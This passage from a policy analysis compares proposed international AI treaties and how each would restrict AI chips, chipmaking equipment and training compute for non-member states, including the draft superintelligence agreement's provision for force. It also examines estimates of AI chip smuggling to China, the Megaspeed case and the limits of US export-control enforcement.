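- Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let companies go on training the largest models under supervision. Its members would not export large numbers of top AI chips to states that had not met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency.
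- Robert Trager and colleagues proposed "jurisdictional certification" in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would certify states that met international standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.
- Scholefield and colleagues proposed their own conditional treaty in March 2025. Governments would audit models above a computing threshold and pause development of any that their AI safety institutes found too risky.

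No government has to follow any of these texts, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist yet.

### What an outside state could not buy

The draft superintelligence agreement has the strictest trade rules. A Coalition Technical Body would track sales of AI chips and the machines that make them, and it would treat three classes of goods differently:

| Goods | Sale to another party | Sale to a non-party |
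|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | No presumption; the United States and China must both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | Unrestricted | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, even between members, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing for much longer. They worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry with other members' help and then leave.

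The rule on other advanced chips would affect the most trade. It covers any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, a level manufacturers reached around 2011. That includes the processors in almost all new phones and laptops, and many chips in cars. The article does not specify whether a chip inside a finished phone counts. If it does, an outside state would need permission from a body under American and Chinese oversight for a large part of its ordinary electronics imports. Belfield's agreement is far narrower and would restrict only state-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them. He and his co-authors estimate that these AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

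The draft agreement would also allow only members to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, whoever sold the chips. Members would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have about 2% of the computing power that the US Remote Access Rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The treaty could not legally oblige a non-party to give up a larger cluster, but the non-party would know that members meant to stop it from having one.

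The rules on renting chips would be more lenient. Companies from outside states could still rent chips in member states, because inspectors there would check that nobody was using them for a banned training run. The United States has no inspectors in most foreign data centres, which helps explain why its own rule limits renting. Scher and colleagues note that members could go further and bar outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

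Under Trager's scheme, an outside state's AI companies would lose customers. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's threat to South Korean electronics exports more than it resembles US chip controls. The scheme differs from the EU AI Act, to which Scholefield and colleagues compare it. A careful company can meet the EU's requirements whatever its government does, but in an uncertified state it would face trade restrictions because of its government's failings.

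The conditional treaty lists no trade limits on non-parties. It would affect their companies mainly when those companies rented computing power in a member state, because cloud providers there would have to report how much each customer used.

### Who decides whether a state qualifies

Belfield gives two versions of his test. In his main description, members may export only to states that the agency has found compliant with its safeguards. In his later description of the agreement's final phase, members withhold chips from states "not participating" in the agency. A state that regulated AI well but had not joined could buy chips under the first version but not the second. The first version is close to the Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant outsiders. Under either version, if a state that had lost access later complied, the members' only obligation would be to reassess its case, and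 Belfield sets no deadline for that.

The draft superintelligence agreement has no general exemption for outsiders that comply. Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but would have trouble joining a treaty that China leads. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could similarly declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles and admit inspectors. Other states might ask for the same terms.

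Joining would also mean accepting rules that two other governments could change. The agreement's Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, which could together amend the treaty for every party. Other parties could only make recommendations. By comparison, the IAEA's board has 35 members. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster to changes in AI, and that these two countries would dominate any agreement anyway. They expect that other powerful states might negotiate seats. A state with little bargaining power would have to choose between accepting rules it could not change and facing the penalties for staying out.

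The terms compare as follows:

| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do members restrict for outsiders? | AI chips, chipmaking machines and other advanced chips | Large quantities of the best AI chips, and the most advanced equipment for making them | Trade in AI products | Nothing |
| Who judges compliance? | The technical body and the Executive Council | The agency, with members deciding on exports | The International AI Organisation | AI safety institutes and auditors |
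| Is a compliant non-party exempt? | No, apart from the arrangement suggested for Taiwan | Unclear | Certification is itself the test | There is no restriction to escape |
| What do members gain? | Chips, AI infrastructure and security | Chips, and help with skills and computing | Trade with other certified states | No specific benefit in the list of provisions |
| What is the strongest measure against an outsider? | Military action | Refusal to supply chips and equipment | Restrictions on trade | None |

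### A small state without a chip industry

Suppose a country of five million people has one large data centre with 2,000 H100s. Its hospitals and banks use the centre to run AI models, and a local company trains models there.

A country that stayed out of the proposed superintelligence agreement could not expect to replace its AI chips. Belfield points out that the best chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them outdated. Within a few years, the country's data centres would be slow and expensive to run by international standards. Its hospitals and banks could rent computing power abroad instead, which would reduce the harm and so weaken the pressure to join. Local AI companies could rent too, but inspectors would monitor what they trained.

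A country cut off from new chips could still use its existing ones for training runs the treaty bans. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. At that rate, the country's 2,000 chips could complete a banned training run in about six days. Members would therefore want to inspect the data centre as well as stop deliveries.

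If the country joined, the centre could stay where it was under the same owner. Inspectors would monitor it, and requests to buy new chips would have a presumption of approval. The local AI company would face the most restrictions. It would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations in advance, hand over its code, give officials access to its data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A training run using the whole centre would reach that level in 84 minutes. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology. A government would probably join if it cared mostly about its hospitals and banks, but would find the choice harder if it wanted a national AI developer.

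The other proposals would put less pressure on this country. Belfield would restrict only large purchases but does not say how large. If 2,000 chips counted as a large purchase, the government would have to set up a system for regulating frontier training, even though its only data centre would need about 19 months for a training run of 10^26 operations. Under Trager's scheme, the local company could lose foreign customers. Under the conditional treaty, the country would face no penalty.

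Denying chips to a country outside the treaty could help members even if it never persuaded that country to join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that when export controls concentrate chips in fewer places, fewer governments have to take part for inspections to work. If most small states owned few advanced chips, inspectors could focus on the other states.

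### A large state that makes its own chips

Suppose a much larger country produces 300,000 AI chips a year, each half as powerful as an H100, in factories that use some imported machines. On the same assumptions, one year's output could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days. That is a hundred times as many operations as the superintelligence agreement would allow in a single run.

If foreign suppliers stopped selling AI chips to the country, it could still train large models, but it would need more of its own chips and more electricity. Losing access to chipmaking machines would hurt more, because the country would struggle to expand its factories or make better chips. But its existing machines can run for many years, and the draft's trade article does not mention the servicing they need. The measures might slow the country's progress a great deal without stopping it.

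Apart from the United States, China is the country that best fits this description. Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by making China a founder of their agreement. Belfield thinks his agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of political hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. His agreement would then put most pressure on states that could not build frontier AI alone, and less on China, the outsider most able to do so. He can reply that the United States restricts chip sales to China anyway, and that his scheme would at least let China regain access by accepting safeguards.

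A powerful founding state could also become an outsider by withdrawing. The superintelligence agreement requires 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the departing state would have to destroy its large AI clusters and chipmaking machines or hand them over. A state that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as giving the United States and China a switch to disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to other countries, which could seize them. Each government would have to trust the others not to use these powers in an unrelated dispute.

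### What members could offer poorer states

Under the proposals, chips would go mainly to states that could already afford them. A country with no large data centre gains little from permission to buy one, and it might also need to train regulators before it could get a certificate. Belfield expects critics to compare his proposed agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many people consider unfair because it lets only some states have a powerful technology. He thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could also resent the limits, since they buy many chips and, when he wrote, had no effective system for regulating frontier AI.

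His defence is that chip controls already affect the whole world and will probably last, so a treaty would add a way to satisfy them. This argument is stronger for China than for most poor countries. US rules require no destination licence for Kenya, for example, so a Kenyan company without Chinese owners can already import advanced chips if it has the money. Certification would therefore be a new barrier for Kenya.

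Governments could make up for this by sharing more of the benefits of AI. Scholefield and colleagues review three inducements that researchers have suggested:

- *A joint laboratory.* Some proposals would let only an international laboratory train models above a certain size. This could make membership valuable if members shared the results, since no company or state could legally build a rival model. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their own treaty's limits.
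- *Shared technology and resources.* States that are not developing frontier AI could receive computing power or access to models. Leading states might also like this because it would help their companies win customers abroad.
- *Trade.* They cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included ways to enforce them.

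Scholefield and colleagues consider shared benefits and trade the most promising of the three, but they include neither in their own treaty's list of provisions. A state with no frontier developers would therefore have little reason to join, apart from wanting the risks reduced, and it would get much of that benefit without joining.

Belfield follows the example of the IAEA in giving his agency a duty to spread the benefits of AI as well as monitor its risks. The agency could help countries with technical skills, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public purposes. The IAEA's combination of inspections and assistance has attracted 178 of the 193 UN member states. Belfield also mentions proposals from a French government commission for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. Either could support an AI treaty, but he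 doesn't include them in his agreement.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would offer parties security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Executive Council members would pay the regular budget, so poorer parties would owe no dues. But the draft doesn't promise any country a quantity of computing power or money to buy it. India and China would not join the Montreal Protocol until its members created a fund and specified its size. An AI treaty that relied on poor countries to join would probably need a similar fund. If its members mainly wanted to keep chips out of those countries, they would have less reason to pay.

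### Would denial speed up rival production?

A state that can't buy chips has more reason to make them, smuggle them or find ways to use fewer. Belfield accepts this but says existing export controls already create the same incentives. In 2024, he judged that smuggling was fairly small and that countries trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry were years if not decades away from having one.

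His reply is strongest for China, which has long been trying to replace foreign chips and would probably continue with or without a treaty. It is weaker for rich states that can currently buy American chips. If a treaty cut off several of them at once, they might pool their money to build chip factories or finance Chinese ones. They would still struggle to get chipmaking machines, so the superintelligence agreement's rule on equipment matters at least as much as its rule on chips. Over ten or twenty years, though, a large enough market of excluded buyers could make it worthwhile for new suppliers to develop those machines.

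Better software could also undermine denial, and more quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, an outside state could get the same result with one eighty-first of the computing. The agreement would ban research that drives this progress, but only in member states. Some of these researchers might move to an outside country that wanted their skills. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and members could pay for something similar.

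Belfield describes a compromise that might reduce the incentive to build rival factories. Members could sell outsiders chips that exchange data with each other only at limited speeds. These chips could still run finished models but would be difficult to combine into a cluster for training large ones. He also discusses chips that stop working unless their digital certificate is regularly renewed. Outside governments might dislike depending on chips that foreigners could switch off, and reliable versions don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues think it could take two to five years to develop protections against tampering by a capable state.

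### Using force against a non-party

The superintelligence agreement allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These actions can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, parties should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Force must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain its aims and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

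#### Who would judge an attack

A single party could decide to attack, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. A non-party could not bring a complaint, since only parties can use the treaty's dispute process.

The parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but the attacked state and its allies outside the treaty would not have made that promise. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but the agreement would extend this to a danger that might arise only after a model had been built. The Charter also takes precedence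 over other treaties, so the parties could not make an unlawful attack lawful by agreeing to it.

A state could become a target without intending to build superintelligence. The draft treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation as having that aim. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. If a non-party trained a similar model for ordinary commercial use, the draft would treat it as trying to build superintelligence, although bombing the data centre might be disproportionate.

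Mistakes would also be likely. Scher and Thiergart think that when a capable state wants to hide what its chips are doing, it is difficult to tell from outside signs such as power use. Inspectors could check inside a member's data centres, but a non-party would have no duty to let them in, so members would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants. Some clusters would be too small to find easily. A state could also spread a training run across many sites, giving an attacker more targets and less certainty of having hit them all.

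#### Would the threat prevent a war or cause one?

Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of force makes war less likely, because a government that expects to lose its data centres has little reason to start a forbidden project. They think states would act against such a project anyway, so it is better to state the conditions for doing so in advance and limit what an attacker may do. They also say members could probably disable data centres without much harm to people nearby.

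Scher and colleagues' historical examples only partly support this. A cyberattack destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. It may have delayed the nuclear programme but didn't end it, and Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge failed.

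The threat would be most convincing against the small country in the earlier example, which has one known data centre and could do little to retaliate, but sanctions would probably be enough to make that country comply. The large country could rebuild destroyed data centres with its own chips. If it also had nuclear weapons, members might not dare to attack, and its leaders would know this. If they defied the threat and members attacked anyway, that could start the kind of war that the treaty's limits on force are supposed to prevent.

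Whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they compare one unauthorised superintelligence to a large nuclear war. Someone who shares that view could reasonably accept some risk of war to prevent an unauthorised superintelligence. A government that thought the danger was much smaller, or that an outsider's project was years from success, would have good reason to keep negotiating.

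The other three proposals avoid this risk by relying on trade or audits, but they cannot stop a determined state that can make its own chips. Offering such a state a seat on the superintelligence agreement's Executive Council may work better than threatening it. The agreement allows new Council members, and a seat would let the large country veto changes to the treaty and help decide how members treat the remaining outsiders.

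## Whether the controls hold in third countries

Any rule that denies chips to outsiders depends on companies in many countries obeying it, including countries whose governments never agreed to it. US chip controls have had this problem since 2022. In this section, an outside state is one that the US neither targets with its controls nor fully trusts, such as Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

Chinese companies have obtained American computing power through such states in three ways. Smugglers have moved chips into China. Subsidiaries and intermediaries have bought chips and installed them abroad or passed them on. Chinese customers have rented time in foreign data centres, which was at least arguably lawful until November 2026. The published estimates cover only smuggling.

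### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or at most a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. Its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

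One estimate of annual chip sales on China's grey market is based on multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. If 75 sellers sold 1,500 chips each, for example, the total would be 112,500. Journalists had found dozens of sellers but knew much less about how many chips each one sold, so the estimate's range is very wide.

*Diversion and resale*, a newer estimate published in April 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

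Epoch AI compares its figures with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for its own estimate of the grey market.

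Epoch AI made a second calculation from the other end of the supply chain. It listed alleged cases of diversion from indictments and press reports, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. The result depends most on the last step. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions and investigators discover a quarter of all diversion, the true total is 600,000. At a discovery rate of 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is under 190,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

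Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly nine-tenths of the list's total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. No court has established the amounts in either case. Epoch AI allows for this by including the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

Even with these doubts, it is hard to argue that smuggling is still as small as CNAS thought in 2023. One defendant has admitted to sending more than a thousand chips, and reporters have seen contracts and photographs of restricted chips in China. It is much less certain whether smugglers supply a tenth or half of China's AI computing power.

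None of the estimates measures what share of companies in third countries obey the rules. Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips make up about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power. American companies own much of that stock, so the share of chips sold to buyers in Southeast Asia and then diverted could be far higher.

### The criminal cases

The US Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most of the money is in one case. The chip counts below come from Epoch AI:

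| Case | Amount | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company | Indictment |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s that reached China | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | Charges against four people, November 2025 |

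The pass-through company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors do not claim that all of them reached China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025 and that brokers diverted most of the others too. Epoch AI therefore assumes that half to all of the $2.5 billion worth went to China.

All four cases involve companies or employees in the United States. US prosecutors can search offices and arrest people there, but a broker in Kuala Lumpur is much harder to reach, so the prosecutions are a poor guide to where most smuggling takes place. But they do show that diversion can begin in the United States, which means better behaviour by third countries would not be enough to stop it.

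Company checks have also failed at times. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia. Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Citing an investigation by the news site The Information, Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that some smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had disguised other servers as the missing ones (*Written Testimony*). Passing an inspection therefore doesn't prove that the chips are still there.

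### Chips bought through subsidiaries and intermediaries

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can install chips there without smuggling anything. The subsidiary needs a US licence to receive the most advanced chips, but sellers had reason to doubt this for a year, until BIS issued guidance in May 2026.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours strict controls, concluded that American companies may have sold an unknown number of high-end chips in the meantime. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) notes that the new guidance let companies keep using chips they had already bought, which suggests that some sales had taken place. The inference is reasonable, but BIS could also have included the provision as a precaution. There is no public estimate of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought this way.

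Sellers may also not know who the real customer is when they sell through intermediaries. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Police had raided 22 places after an anonymous tip. The suppliers, Dell and Supermicro, had sold the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for help, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

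Singapore could bring this case without enforcing US export rules, because lying to a supplier is a crime under its own law. Prosecutors don't have to show that the servers reached China, so a conviction would leave open where they went. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the case as smuggling. It lists 5,600 H100s worth $140 million for one defendant, Li Ming, and about 10,000 worth $250 million for the company Aperia. The two values add up to the $390 million in Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

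### Rented computing power

Renting may have given Chinese companies more computing power than either of the other routes, but nobody has measured how much. Epoch AI left renting out of its estimate because US rules generally allowed it at the time.

The best evidence of its scale comes from internal documents that Reuters reviewed from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The documents cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025 and record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. One entry, under an agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time.

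That is about $3.5 million per system, roughly the price of a 72-chip rack. If the order was for GB200 racks, the order would total about 1.14 billion TPP, or 95 times what a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. However, contracts don't show how much equipment Megaspeed installed, and the documents don't show who used the computing power.

According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary, citing press reports, that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. If so, the controls failed at one of their main purposes even where every company followed the rules as most lawyers then understood them. BIS now disputes that understanding, at least for data centres that rented mostly to one Chinese company.

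More rental capacity was in development when the rules changed. A Malaysian data centre known as A201 is due to open in 2027 and supply a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. A licence application from its supplier would be a sign of compliance, but the rule would be working much less well if the customer moved to several small data centres, each under the limit.

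### Why Singapore's 22% is misleading

People have often cited the gap between Nvidia's revenue from Singapore and its deliveries there as evidence of smuggling. Singapore's second trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that from August to October 2024, Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1% (Fortune (2025)). In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was still citing similar figures, which The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* dates to 2025.

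The two figures measure different things. The 22% is the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers' offices in Singapore. Many international companies pay for equipment through an office there and have it delivered elsewhere. Nvidia said that its filings listed billing locations, not shipping locations, and that many of these products were for the United States and other Western countries (Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025)).

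A rough calculation shows that the gap can't all be smuggling. Nvidia's revenue in that quarter was about $35 billion, so it billed $7.7 billion to Singapore and delivered less than $350 million worth there. At $30,000 per chip, the difference would equal about 245,000 chips in three months, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024.

Growth in the Singapore figure is misleading too. It rose from $2.3 billion in Nvidia's 2023 financial year to $23.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, notes that many observers suspected smuggling. But Nvidia's total revenue also grew almost fivefold, so Singapore's share only roughly doubled, from about 8% to 18%. That increase could just mean that more customers had moved their billing there.

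The billing explanation does not prove that no diversion took place. Nvidia reported that US-based customers placed over 99% of the orders, by value, for controlled data-centre products that it billed to Singapore in the first half of its 2026 financial year. Wccftech took this to rule out diversion from Singapore to China, but chips ordered by a US-based customer can still end up elsewhere. The defendants in the largest smuggling case are employees of Supermicro, an American company.

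The remaining 1% of Nvidia's sales is still a few hundred million dollars' worth of deliveries a quarter, enough for thousands of chips. Singapore's government says it tracks how companies use those chips, but it can't do the same for chips that its companies buy and send straight to another country.

Nvidia has since begun reporting sales by the location of customers' headquarters, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of Nvidia's 2026 annual filing. This doesn't solve the problem, because the headquarters may not be where Nvidia ships the products. An investigator would need delivery records for individual servers and evidence that the servers had stayed where they were delivered.

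### Megaspeed and divided enforcement

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, and the difference is Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips.

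A gap between imports and an inventory can have innocent causes, since some chips may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, relaying the New York Times, reports that some chips were still in their boxes when an American official went to the company's Malaysian data centre in September 2024. This made officials suspect that the company might send the chips to China, but they had no firm evidence.

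Several authorities then investigated, each with part of the information:

- Singapore's police and customs opened a case in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases.
- BIS asked Nvidia for its sales records in May. In June it inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officials and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang.
- Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.
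- The US Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

Singapore had the power to search Megaspeed's offices, but many of the chips were in Malaysia, and some had never entered Singapore, according to ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026). The Americans could get records from Nvidia but needed Singapore's help to inspect Megaspeed. Wong said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). American investigators may have withheld information to protect a criminal case or intelligence sources, but this left Singapore with less evidence for its own case.

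HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that the police found too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six other people is still open.

Megaspeed kept obtaining chips after Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. ABC Color cites American press reports that Megaspeed bought more than $800 million worth of chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026, after the listing. Some of these could have been deliveries of earlier orders. Megaspeed also bought from server makers, so a ban on direct sales by Nvidia would have stopped only part of its supply. In October 2025, four months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia was still saying publicly that it had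 found no evidence of diversion.

#### The delay in Washington

BIS didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. In the weeks before, news reports about a relationship between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had drawn wide attention to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay, and Cantwell wrote that the Commerce Department had held back restrictions despite repeated national security warnings.

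Secrecy is a weak explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. Agencies sometimes postpone a listing to avoid alerting the people they are investigating, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the inspection, if not earlier. BIS also had little to lose by listing the company, since it needs only a significant risk of diversion to do so and can act before a criminal trial.

The reason may have been broader, since BIS had listed nobody else for more than a year either. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, the administration had held back listings for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with China. This doesn't prove that Megaspeed benefited from the same policy, but it makes a shortage of investigators a less convincing explanation.

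#### What remains unproven

Megaspeed denies breaking US export controls. The Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang when it described the case in November 2026. The documents Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China. American officials suspect Huang worked for Chinese intelligence but have not reached a firm conclusion. China calls the accusation groundless.

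Megaspeed might therefore have smuggled chips, rented them to Chinese customers under rules that seemed to allow it, or done both. If it smuggled 50,000 chips, licensing and inspections failed, but if it kept them in Malaysia and rented them out, the inspections may have worked and the gap was in the rules.

### Did trade move to countries with looser rules?

If unequal treatment diverts trade, chip shipments should shift to countries without a licence requirement each time BIS tightens the rules elsewhere. The American cases fit this to some extent. ALX Solutions allegedly sent goods through Singapore and Malaysia, and the Florida defendants allegedly used Malaysia and Thailand. Exports to these countries did not require a destination licence at the time.

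The timing also seems to fit. BIS extended the requirement to about 40 countries in October 2023, and estimates of smuggling rose from at most a few thousand chips in 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2024. But the 2023 figure was an informed guess and the 2024 figure came from a model, so the change of method could explain part of the increase. Nvidia was also making far more H100s, which gave smugglers more to buy.

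The clearest example of smuggling responding to a rule came in 2025. After the United States restricted the H20 chip in April, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months, according to the Financial Times, which Epoch AI cites. When it lifted the restriction in July, grey-market demand appeared to fall. This is good evidence that controls on China increase smuggling. It is much weaker evidence about differences between third countries, because the rules for those countries did not change.

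Several other things would have brought chips to Southeast Asia anyway. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built across the border in Malaysia instead. American cloud companies were expanding in the region. According to UN figures cited by CNA, Thailand attracted $9 billion in data-centre investment in the first nine months of 2025, and Malaysia $4 billion. Demand also came from Chinese customers who wanted to rent computing power lawfully.

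A licence requirement doesn't seem to be enough to prevent diversion, either. In its report on the Singapore fraud case, CNA mentions a US inquiry into organised smuggling from Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, although exporters had needed a licence for the Emirates since 2023. The strength of a country's own law is an equally poor guide to where diversion happens. Singapore and Malaysia feature in most of the well-known cases even though both have export control laws, while Thailand has not fully put its system into effect and Indonesia has no dedicated one. Singapore and Malaysia's ports, data centres and trading companies probably attract smugglers more than weak laws do.

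The November 2026 rule may provide a better test. Exporters now need a licence for Malaysia but not for India or the Philippines. If deliveries to Malaysian companies fall and orders from newly founded companies in Manila rise sharply, displacement will be the obvious explanation. A general slowdown in the region would suggest that the licences were delaying ordinary projects. To distinguish the two, researchers will need figures for chips delivered to each country, which Nvidia does not publish.

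### How much BIS can enforce

BIS can inspect a buyer abroad only with the host government's cooperation. In December 2023 its head of enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, told Congress that if a government keeps delaying an inspection, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List after 60 days, which makes exports to it harder (Axelrod (2023)). After another 60 days, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. The penalty falls on a buyer who may have had no part in the delay, though it gives the buyer a reason to complain to its government.

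This procedure would not have helped with Megaspeed, because Singapore allowed the inspection. The harder task is following up the thousands of shipments that nobody has reported. In 2024 a single BIS officer handled inspections for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave BIS about $191 million that year, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and the money had to cover every kind of controlled export. An official said in a speech that, because resources are limited, pursuing one investigation means not pursuing others (BIS).

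The administration says that penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden years. That figure is hard to interpret, since BIS fined a single company, the disk-drive maker Seagate, $300 million in 2023. Larger fines also do little to deter a shell company that will have closed before anyone investigates it.

The new licence requirements will create more work for officials, who must now review sales to five more countries case by case, read monthly reports from American companies and judge whether data centres have described their customers honestly. Unless BIS gets more staff, it could spend its time on applications from companies that are trying to comply rather than on smugglers, who don't apply for licences.

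*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes having companies do more of the checking. Only certified distributors could sell the chips, only preapproved logistics companies could carry them, and digital shipping documents would make each one easier to trace. CSIS thinks evasion is probably more common than people suspect. Its system could help the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice a missing shipment sooner, wherever the buyer is, but BIS or a local authority would still have to look for it.

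## How governments respond, and what reversals do to credibility

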